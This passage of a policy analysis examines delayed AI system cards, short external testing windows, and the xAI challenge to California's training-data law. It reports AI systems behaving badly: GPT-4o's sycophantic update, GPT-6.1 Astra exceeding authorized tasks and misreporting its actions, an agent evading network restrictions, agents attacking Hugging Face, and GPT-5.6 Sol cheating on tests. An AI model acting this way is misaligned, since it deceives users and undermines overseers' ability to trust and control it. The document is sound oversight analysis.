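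Suppose a developer's new model will take the lead when it launches, and a rival will overtake it on a fixed date seven weeks after the planned launch. If the developer delays launch by two weeks to finish the system card, it loses 14 of its 49 days in the lead, or 29%. A delay of 23 days, the lag for Deep Research, would take up 47% of the lead, and one of 42 days, the lag for Grok 4, would take up 86%. The last two figures assume that finishing the card first would have delayed launch by the full lag, which is probably too pessimistic for a company that starts writing earlier.

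Time in the lead is only a proxy for commercial value. Customers also care about price and speed, and many have contracts or software that tie them to a supplier. A model also keeps selling after a rival passes it. OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and kept it in use in some form until at least February 2026, so a two-week delay would have taken up less than 5% of those ten months. Time in the lead can also understate the loss from a delay. A launch may win customers who stay for years, so a developer that gives up two weeks in the lead could lose more than 29% of the benefit of leading.

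Developers don't release every model to compete for the lead. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, so fear of losing first place is a poor explanation for its missing system card, and saving labor is a more likely one.

### Changes that have no release date

Developers also change models that are already in use. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users quickly noticed that it had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The model kept the same name, and its system card described an earlier version. A table of launches and cards would omit the episode, even though the update changed how a very widely used product responded to people.

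Some changes don't involve retraining. OpenAI's release notes for January 22, 2026 describe a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant, made by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. In July 2025, xAI also used system prompt changes to correct some of Grok 4's bad behavior, including its habit of looking up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. It posted the revised prompts on GitHub, although it had published no card for the model at the time. Both companies told the public what they had changed, but a changelog entry or a list of prompts doesn't show whether the change made the model safer or more dangerous.

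*AI Transparency Atlas* finds this typical and reports that major capability updates, training adjustments and safety interventions rarely lead to updated documentation. Even a card published on time can therefore go out of date. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that it was continually changing its models, so the scores for older models came from recent versions of them and might differ slightly from the scores in earlier cards.

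A new card for every adjustment would be excessive, and most changes of tone are harmless. But the developer decides which changes matter before the public has used the new version. OpenAI presumably would not have released its GPT-4o update if it had expected the update to cause trouble.

OpenAI has since documented some updates more formally. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to the models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and an addendum for a further update to GPT-6 Luna dated October 29. An addendum takes much less work to write than a full card because it only needs to cover what has changed.

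### Does a fast cadence make cards late?

OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra came 4 to 11 weeks apart. If speed alone made cards late, several of these releases should have had late cards.

The clearest counterexample to late publication is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It is dated September 3, the day OpenAI launched the model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a limited set of organizations had access at first, so the public could read the card before most people could use the model. Deep Research's first customers, by contrast, had gone 23 days without a card.

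OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6 at the preview stage and promised an updated version for the general release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a note that OpenAI revised it on April 24, 2026, to describe safeguards for the API, so the card was out by then. These dates show no sign of a gap like those of 2025, though they don't prove that either card appeared on the first day of access.

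Publishing a card early and revising it later avoids nearly all the harm of waiting, because the first version doesn't have to be final, but early readers get a less careful document. On September 9, six days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It added a caution that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings. Someone choosing a supplier on launch day would have found that caution useful.

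The card OpenAI published on time included some bad news. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, used it to describe a model that was much harder to monitor than its predecessors and unusually aware of being tested.

GPT-6 Astra is a weak test of the effect of speed, however, because OpenAI had slowed its release. On August 7, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and would expand its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also paused some of the model's training for two weeks after its agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The staff who wrote the card probably had more time than the original schedule allowed.

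The law also changed when SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after all four of the 2025 cases. Since then, OpenAI has had a legal reason to publish on time, as well as more practice and formats that take less work, such as the addendum. The dates don't show how much each of these influences mattered, but they make it hard to argue that a company releasing a major model every two months has no time to document it.

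To better infer why a company published late, researchers would need dates that companies rarely publish, such as when testers first had access, when they finished, and when lawyers received a draft. A late card would suggest caution if the lawyers had a complete draft two weeks before launch, and haste if the last tests ended the night before.

### The model that OpenAI did not launch

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized tasks and for telling users accurately what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes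 carried on without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe.

The model was also less likely than its predecessor to slack off when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI gave up the improvement a day before its annual developer conference, as The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. This shows that competitive pressure does not always prevail.

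But circumstances made it easier than usual for OpenAI to hold the model back. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, so OpenAI still had a new flagship model to sell while it worked on the next one. A launch would also have been unusually risky, because three days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and it had halted other tool-using work with its most capable models. Releasing a model that was known to exceed its authority would have been hard to defend to customers or regulators. A company with an aging product and no recent scandal might have decided differently on the same test results.

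The decision also left the public with little documentation. The state laws require developers to publish documentation only for models they deploy. Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra's failures mostly from Jain's interview. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal notes that the report didn't identify them. Other developers could have learned from those results, since they are building similar agents.

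OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* presents it as a faster, cheaper model and compares its price with that of GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the same generation. Terra's safety document, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated October 26, less than a month after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It includes a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

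## What staff and outside testers say about time and people

Release dates show how late a card was, but only the people who did the work can say whether they ran out of time. Most of their public testimony concerns OpenAI and comes from two newspaper investigations, one in 2024 and one in 2025. Outside testers have published how many days they had to test particular models.

### One week for GPT-4o

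OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for dangerous capabilities to meet the launch date. The newspaper's three sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers had to finish the tests in a week.

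A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks, confirmed that the tests took a week and admitted that the timing had been "squeezed", but he considered a week long enough. A company spokesperson denied cutting corners. Staff had prepared by rehearsing the tests and lining up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's leaders had also agreed that if the results were alarming, they would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A bad result would therefore not necessarily have delayed the launch, so staff had less reason to play one down.

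Interpreting the results was harder to prepare for. The preparedness team warned the advisory group reviewing its findings that there would be little time to analyze them. Reviewers in a hurry are more likely to accept a reassuring score without asking how the testers got it.

However, the single week covered only part of the testing. Outside experts tested versions of GPT-4o from early March until late June, according to OpenAI's system card, which the blogger miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. About ten weeks of that period came before the launch and six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI held back at first. "One week of safety testing" is accurate for the tests most relevant to catastrophic risk, but too harsh as a description of GPT-4o's testing as a whole.

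### Days instead of months

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published by the Financial Times in April, reported a more general decline in testing time. Its eight sources, OpenAI staff and outside testers, had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. Testers found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), so a test lasting a few days could have missed them.

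The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also describes two complaints from the sources about what OpenAI tested. First, OpenAI ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved during a model's development, and then continued to change the model. Second, it had promised to fine-tune models for some tests, which means training them further on specialized data to see what a determined attacker could get out of them, but had done this only with older, less capable models. For example, OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a newer model, gave a fine-tuned result on a biological task for GPT-4o but none for o3-mini.

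OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no agreed standard required fine-tuning. In The Decoder's account, OpenAI defended the quality of the testing but did not dispute the number of days.

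The testimony is better evidence of how long the tests lasted than of whether they were adequate, because testers nearly always want more time and those who were content had little reason to contact a newspaper. Readers can't tell whether the eight sources worked on eight models or on one. But the group included people inside and outside the company, and OpenAI had already admitted to a one-week test the year before, so much of the fall from six months had happened by May 2024, well before the Financial Times reported it.

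The sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that no law made companies tell the public what their models could do. He said he had given up equity in OpenAI to be free to criticize it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Giving up equity is some evidence of sincerity, but he had left a year before the 2025 tests and did not witness them.

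News reports can also exaggerate testimony. In the same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time", according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, a copy of TechCrunch's article, includes a correction that METR had not meant it had less time for o3 than for OpenAI's earlier model o1. According to miclchen's dates, METR had six days with o1-preview, an early version of o1, and about 15 days for its work on o3 and a smaller model.

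### How long outside testers get

The table gives the times that developers or testers have stated for models released in 2025 and early 2026. They come from a list that miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked. METR's own pages support two of the entries. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release and GPT-5 four weeks before release. The two government testers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

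| Model | Release | Outside tester | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks, with access 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before release |
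| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In the paper's list of access times, only METR's access to GPT-5 was that long. The list leaves out models whose testers did not state a time, so it may not be typical, but Brundage and colleagues also found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

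The testing windows were all short, but they did not shrink steadily. OpenAI gave METR its longest window in the middle of 2025, four months after the Financial Times article, and Anthropic gave the shortest window. Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If rivalry alone set the length of these windows, OpenAI would probably not have extended METR's.

The figures also give little information about testing inside the companies. A developer's own staff can try out a model throughout its training, so they may have months to test it when an outside tester has a week. However, the length of access overstates the time available for testing. METR received GPT-5 on July 10 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to act on those results and write them up before it released the model on August 7.

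### How a short window thins a document

If outside testers receive a model ten days before launch, they start with the tests they already have. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. A model with a new kind of ability can therefore be tested only with methods designed for its predecessors, and the model card will not cover the new ability.

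Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Apollo, which studies whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, received a first checkpoint 12 days before launch and a second two days later. It declined because it expected that developing the experiments it wanted would take a significant amount of time. Few other published cases link a lack of time so directly to a missing result.

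Testers in a hurry also run each test fewer times. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts, the chance of never seeing it in 50 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 300 attempts, the chance falls to 5%. More computers would let testers run more attempts, but somebody often has to read what the model did in each one.

Next, testers have to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model may fail a task because the task is beyond it, or because it lacked a suitable tool or set of instructions. Testers have to adjust the setup repeatedly to find out which. METR tested o3 only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. After six days with o1-preview, METR could not confidently put an upper limit on its capabilities. Weak elicitation usually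 makes a model look less capable than it is, so a card can report a low score truthfully and still understate the danger.

Unexpected test results need further investigation. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

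METR decided that none of these was a robust measurement. It did not blame the deadline, and its report gives no number of days. But resolving such a discrepancy means repairing the tasks and rerunning them, which a tester cannot do a few days before launch. METR instead relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. An outside evaluation that relies on the developer's own figures adds less to a system card than its inclusion suggests.

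The results may also describe a different version of the model from the one released. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and SecureBio, which runs biosecurity tests, assessed two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. Longer testing windows can make this worse, as Charnock and colleagues mention. If the final version is ready only ten days before launch, testers who need 28 days must start 18 days earlier, on a previous version, unless the company delays the release.

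The LessWrong writer annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that developers file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor. They could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed period, which would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The auditor would know which version had waited. Because the rule would also cover use inside the company, a developer could not avoid it by postponing the public launch.

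Writing and clearance take up the last days. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. Such a review adds another deadline and gives the company a way to control what testers say.

Lack of time explains missing test results much better than it explains a developer's failure to say they are missing. A developer that had no time for a test can say so in its card on launch day. METR needed one sentence to say that it could not put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities, and Anthropic needed little more to report that Apollo had declined.

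### The people who do the work

More time helps only if there are people to use it. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned the head of its preparedness team, Aleksander Mądry. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in spring 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work and that a single advisory group had taken over governing it. Sharing the work could bring more people to it, but it could also leave nobody with the time or authority to chase up a missing chapter of a system card.

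Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who left OpenAI in the months up to May 2024. One was Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team and complained that it was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The team did long-term research on controlling far more capable future systems, so its losses may have had little effect on system cards. The departures are clearer evidence of dissatisfaction among safety staff than of a shortage of testers, and OpenAI may have hired replacements.

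Outside testing also takes up staff time at the company. Employees have to set up the testers' access, protect confidential material and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues warn that the employees who know how to do this may not have the time, and suggest that companies appoint a dedicated liaison.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI dismissed him around the beginning of October 2026, together with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI put nothing in writing when it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the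 company's commitment to safety* (2026), and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because neither side has published what information was at issue. The three researchers warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are right, a lack of complaints from OpenAI's staff would be poor evidence that testers have enough time. Employees who speak anonymously may exaggerate. Outside testers who speak under their own names may be too polite, since developers decide whether they get access at all. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies provide it with access and with free use of their models.

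### Whether automation has loosened the constraint

In 2025, OpenAI defended itself largely by pointing to automated testing, and the argument has some merit. A week of automated tests in 2025 could cover more than a month of manual work in 2022, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing was done. Automation has also produced material for system cards. OpenAI reported many of GPT-5.6's faults after a "deployment simulation" based on samples of real use, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR (2025) found automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helpful in its evaluation, although extending the method would take considerable work.

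But automation speeds up only some of the steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluation takes 20 days, with eight spent running the tests and 12 spent designing them and interpreting the results. Running the tests eight times faster would cut the total to 13 days, which is still longer than most of the windows in the table. Some tests are also hard to shorten. annawang argues that problems with long tasks, memory or large groups of cooperating agents are harder to find in short periods. For example, a three-day test can't reveal a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for ten days, even if the testers use more computers.

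Automated results also need checking, and more capable models have made this harder. A program that only records whether GPT-5.6 Sol reached the right answer would have counted its cheating as success. The Hugging Face attack was so large that METR's investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls "often-unreliable AI agents". They also could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and automation could not make up for this limited access.

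Sometimes evidence about a model's safety emerges only after release. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence did not exist at launch, so the system card could not have included it, however much of the work was automated.

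### More time, away from the launch

Governments and companies have begun to allow longer tests. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to offer the government a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. That month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers. A developer that delays a release loses less to its rivals if every other major developer delays too.

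OpenAI has also begun to separate some outside assessments from its release dates. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four organizations, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, long enough to develop the kind of experiment it had no time for with Claude Opus 4.6. Transluce, another research organization, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. Two days after signing the agreements, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that new safety requirements were slowing its releases, which fits its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

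There are limits on what the public will learn from the longer assessments. Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

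## Company statements and court claims that disclosure helps rivals

Developers worry that rivals will learn from their safety documents, which is also partly why they check outside testers' reports for confidential information. A detailed report on a model can show a competitor which data the developer used, how much computing power the training took, which methods worked and which weaknesses remain. From these, the competitor can guess what the developer will work on next. The competitor gets this information free, while the developer may have paid for a dozen failed experiments to learn it. Epoch AI found that the median lead lasts seven weeks, so a detail that helps a rival catch up one week sooner would shorten a typical lead by a seventh. In Verrecchia's model of disclosure, this loss is a proprietary cost, and a high enough one would keep even the developer of a very safe AI model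 from publishing.

### From the GPT-4 report to DeepMind's publication rules

In the best-known case, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI didn't say which details it withheld for competitive reasons and which for safety. It planned to give more information to outside parties who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness.

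The same document included a system card of about 60 pages, with examples of harmful answers from early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI could keep its training methods secret and still publish a lot about safety. A developer that cites competition as its reason for not publishing a system card needs to explain why it couldn't do the same.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of research papers and was holding back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Its sources, current and former researchers, also described a reluctance to publish papers that made Gemini look worse than other companies' models. That second motive has little to do with helping rivals, since the damage would come from customers reading the paper. The rules concerned research papers, so they are only indirect evidence about model cards. But a six-month hold suggests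 that Google expected a finding to lose much of its commercial value in that time. If so, a developer could publish its test results at launch and the sensitive methods six months later.

### What xAI said rivals would learn

In both of these episodes, the competitive argument appeared only in a sentence or a press report. xAI had to set it out at length when it sued to block California's AB 2013, a law on training data that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems to post documentation that includes a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering 12 topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists them. Developers must identify the sources or owners of the datasets, describe the types of data and give the number of data points, which can be a general range. They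 must also state whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, when they collected it, how and why they cleaned it, and whether they used computer-generated (synthetic) data.

AB 2013 covers systems released since the start of 2022, with no exception for small companies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition. The law does not require companies to disclose anything about dangers, tests or safeguards, but the lawsuit matters for safety documentation because the same arguments could apply there.

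xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary of its data the next day. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their size and the methods it uses to clean them. If rivals learned its sources, they would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. Knowing the size of its datasets would help them find gaps in their own, and the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI considers most useful.

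The motion gives the example of a developer training a model on legal texts. Most developers would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also used Justia, a legal information site, might get distinct data and a better model. The example shows that a developer's use of a public source can be a secret. Such a secret might be short-lived, though, because a competent rival could think of Justia independently.

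Under California law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI said it used confidentiality agreements, secure storage and limits on which employees could see which datasets. It then cited the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property, and xAI argued that forced publication destroys them because their value depends on secrecy.

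Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that whether forced disclosure is a taking of property depends partly on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards. Its takings claim is therefore strongest for the two older models. Their data is presumably worth the least to rivals, unless xAI still uses it to train new models.

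xAI also claimed that the law violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" were unconstitutionally vague. As part of the speech argument, it said that customers care how a model performs, and that it already publishes this. Its example was the model card for Grok 4 Fast, which reports tests for political bias and for how the model responds when asked to give a wrong answer. xAI was thus happy to treat test results as a service to customers, and confined its trade-secret claim to data. That makes fear of rivals an unlikely explanation for the six weeks in 2025 when Grok 4 had no card, since the missing document would have consisted largely of test results.

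### Why the judge refused to block the law

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, because it had published only a partial summary and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about marketing technology. xAI had argued that differences between companies' datasets matter, but admitted that many of them overlap. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

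xAI can hardly describe a secret in a public filing, but judges can accept evidence under seal, and xAI's own motion cites a court order that protected training data from disclosure in a lawsuit against OpenAI. So xAI's failure to give specifics is some evidence against its claim, though not much this early in a case.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. American courts apply tests of different strictness to laws that compel speech. Under strict scrutiny, California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Under the intermediate test, Central Hudson, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, Zauderer, allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial statements if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome.

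Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information for choosing between products, and he applied the intermediate test. He wrote that it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use information about training data. In The Volokh Conspiracy's extracts, he nevertheless saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning. He was also unconvinced by xAI's claim that the law is too vague, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

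After the ruling, xAI could still produce evidence that particular datasets or cleaning methods are trade secrets, or that summaries help consumers so little that the law goes further than necessary. The judge also didn't decide how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, so it remains unclear how much the law would force xAI to reveal.

### The appeal and what it could change

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It complained that Bernal had accepted mere consumer curiosity was not a sufficient reason for the law, then ruled against it on speculation that California might find a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California responded, Popular AI reports, that the company had not identified any specific secret it would have to publish. In its reply,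 xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about what to collect.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, and a coalition of scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label, which lists what is in a food without explaining how to make it. The comparison works for the sources and types of data, but less well for the questions about how a developer cleaned its data and what each dataset contributes, because the answers come closer to explaining how to make the model.

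The brief cites recent system cards from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in arguing that the duty isn't unduly burdensome. But if voluntary disclosures weaken a company's later claim that disclosure would harm it, its lawyers have a reason to recommend shorter cards.

The judges heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and seemed sceptical of xAI's case. They pointed to recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). But one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By November 28 the court had not published a decision. AB 2013 remained in force, and the proceedings before Bernal were on hold.

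Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could also undermine the laws that require safety documentation, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The trade-secret claim is less of a threat to SB 53, which already lets developers redact trade secrets. The speech claim doesn't depend on secrecy, so if strict scrutiny applied, a company could resist publishing a test result without showing that any rival would benefit from it.

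Ben Rashkovich, LASST's senior counsel, told Transformer one could plausibly say that xAI wants no government disclosure requirements for AI at all. He is a lawyer for the other side, and companies that sue usually make every argument they can. Still, a trade secret exemption would give a company worried only about rivals most of what it needed.

### How much OpenAI and Anthropic revealed

OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries under AB 2013 without suing. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers its systems together and divides their data into broad groups: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the datasets' size as "trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words). According to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California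 Statute* (2026), both summaries stop well short of the dataset-specific details that developers regard as competitively sensitive. Sokhansanj thought both summaries were general, especially OpenAI's. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to base their summaries on these two.

Anthropic's training data disclosure may not have taken much effort. Tyler Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, thought it looked entirely AI-generated and concluded that the company and its peers weren't taking the law seriously. He judged it AI-generated partly from the formatting, which is weak evidence, and an AI-drafted summary could still be accurate.

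Commentators have used these summaries against xAI. *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, argues that if similar companies can comply without giving away secrets, xAI must explain why it is different. But OpenAI and Anthropic left out the details that xAI says are valuable. They may agree that those details are valuable and think the law doesn't require them. xAI's limited summary also names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. The three companies seem to disagree mainly about whether a vague summary is enough. xAI has little reason to worry if California accepts OpenAI's summary, but OpenAI and Anthropic may start making xAI's argument if the state demands more detail.

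European rules call for more specific disclosure. Under the European Commission's template for public summaries of training content, developers name large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most scraped text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a single model and its later releases. Rivals can learn more from summaries of individual models because they can compare one model with the next. Over the next few years, these summaries may provide better evidence than the lawsuit of whether such disclosure hurts anyone.

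### What a rival could use in a safety report

Most of a safety report isn't about training data, and the competitive argument is much weaker for some of its contents than for others. In their report on frontier AI policy for California, Bommasani and colleagues respond that publishing information does a company little competitive harm if its rivals already have it. Rivals can learn a good deal without a system card by hiring one another's staff, reading one another's research and trying one another's models once they are on sale.

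The table gives a judgment of how useful each part of a safety report would be if the developer published it in full technical detail. A summary of any part would be much less useful to both groups.

| Part of the report | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | High | Moderate |
| Compute | Moderate | Low |
| Test scores | Low | Low to moderate |
| Test methods | Moderate | High for some tests |
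| Safeguards | Moderate | High |
| Incidents | Low to moderate | High until fixed |

xAI is probably right that disclosing a developer's exact training data sources, mixing proportions and filtering rules would help rivals. Developers spend heavily on finding good combinations, and a rival can't easily work them out from the finished model. Broad categories are less sensitive, since every competitor knows that large models learn from public web pages. Companies also announce some sources themselves, as OpenAI did with its 2024 licensing deals with News Corp and Reddit. A system card needs very little of the valuable detail. For example, it can state that the developer removed material on dangerous pathogens without listing the websites that remained.

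**Compute.** The amount of computing power used in training helps a rival judge whether a model improved because of better methods or more hardware. Combined with other figures, it reveals more. A standard approximation for the number of operations in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

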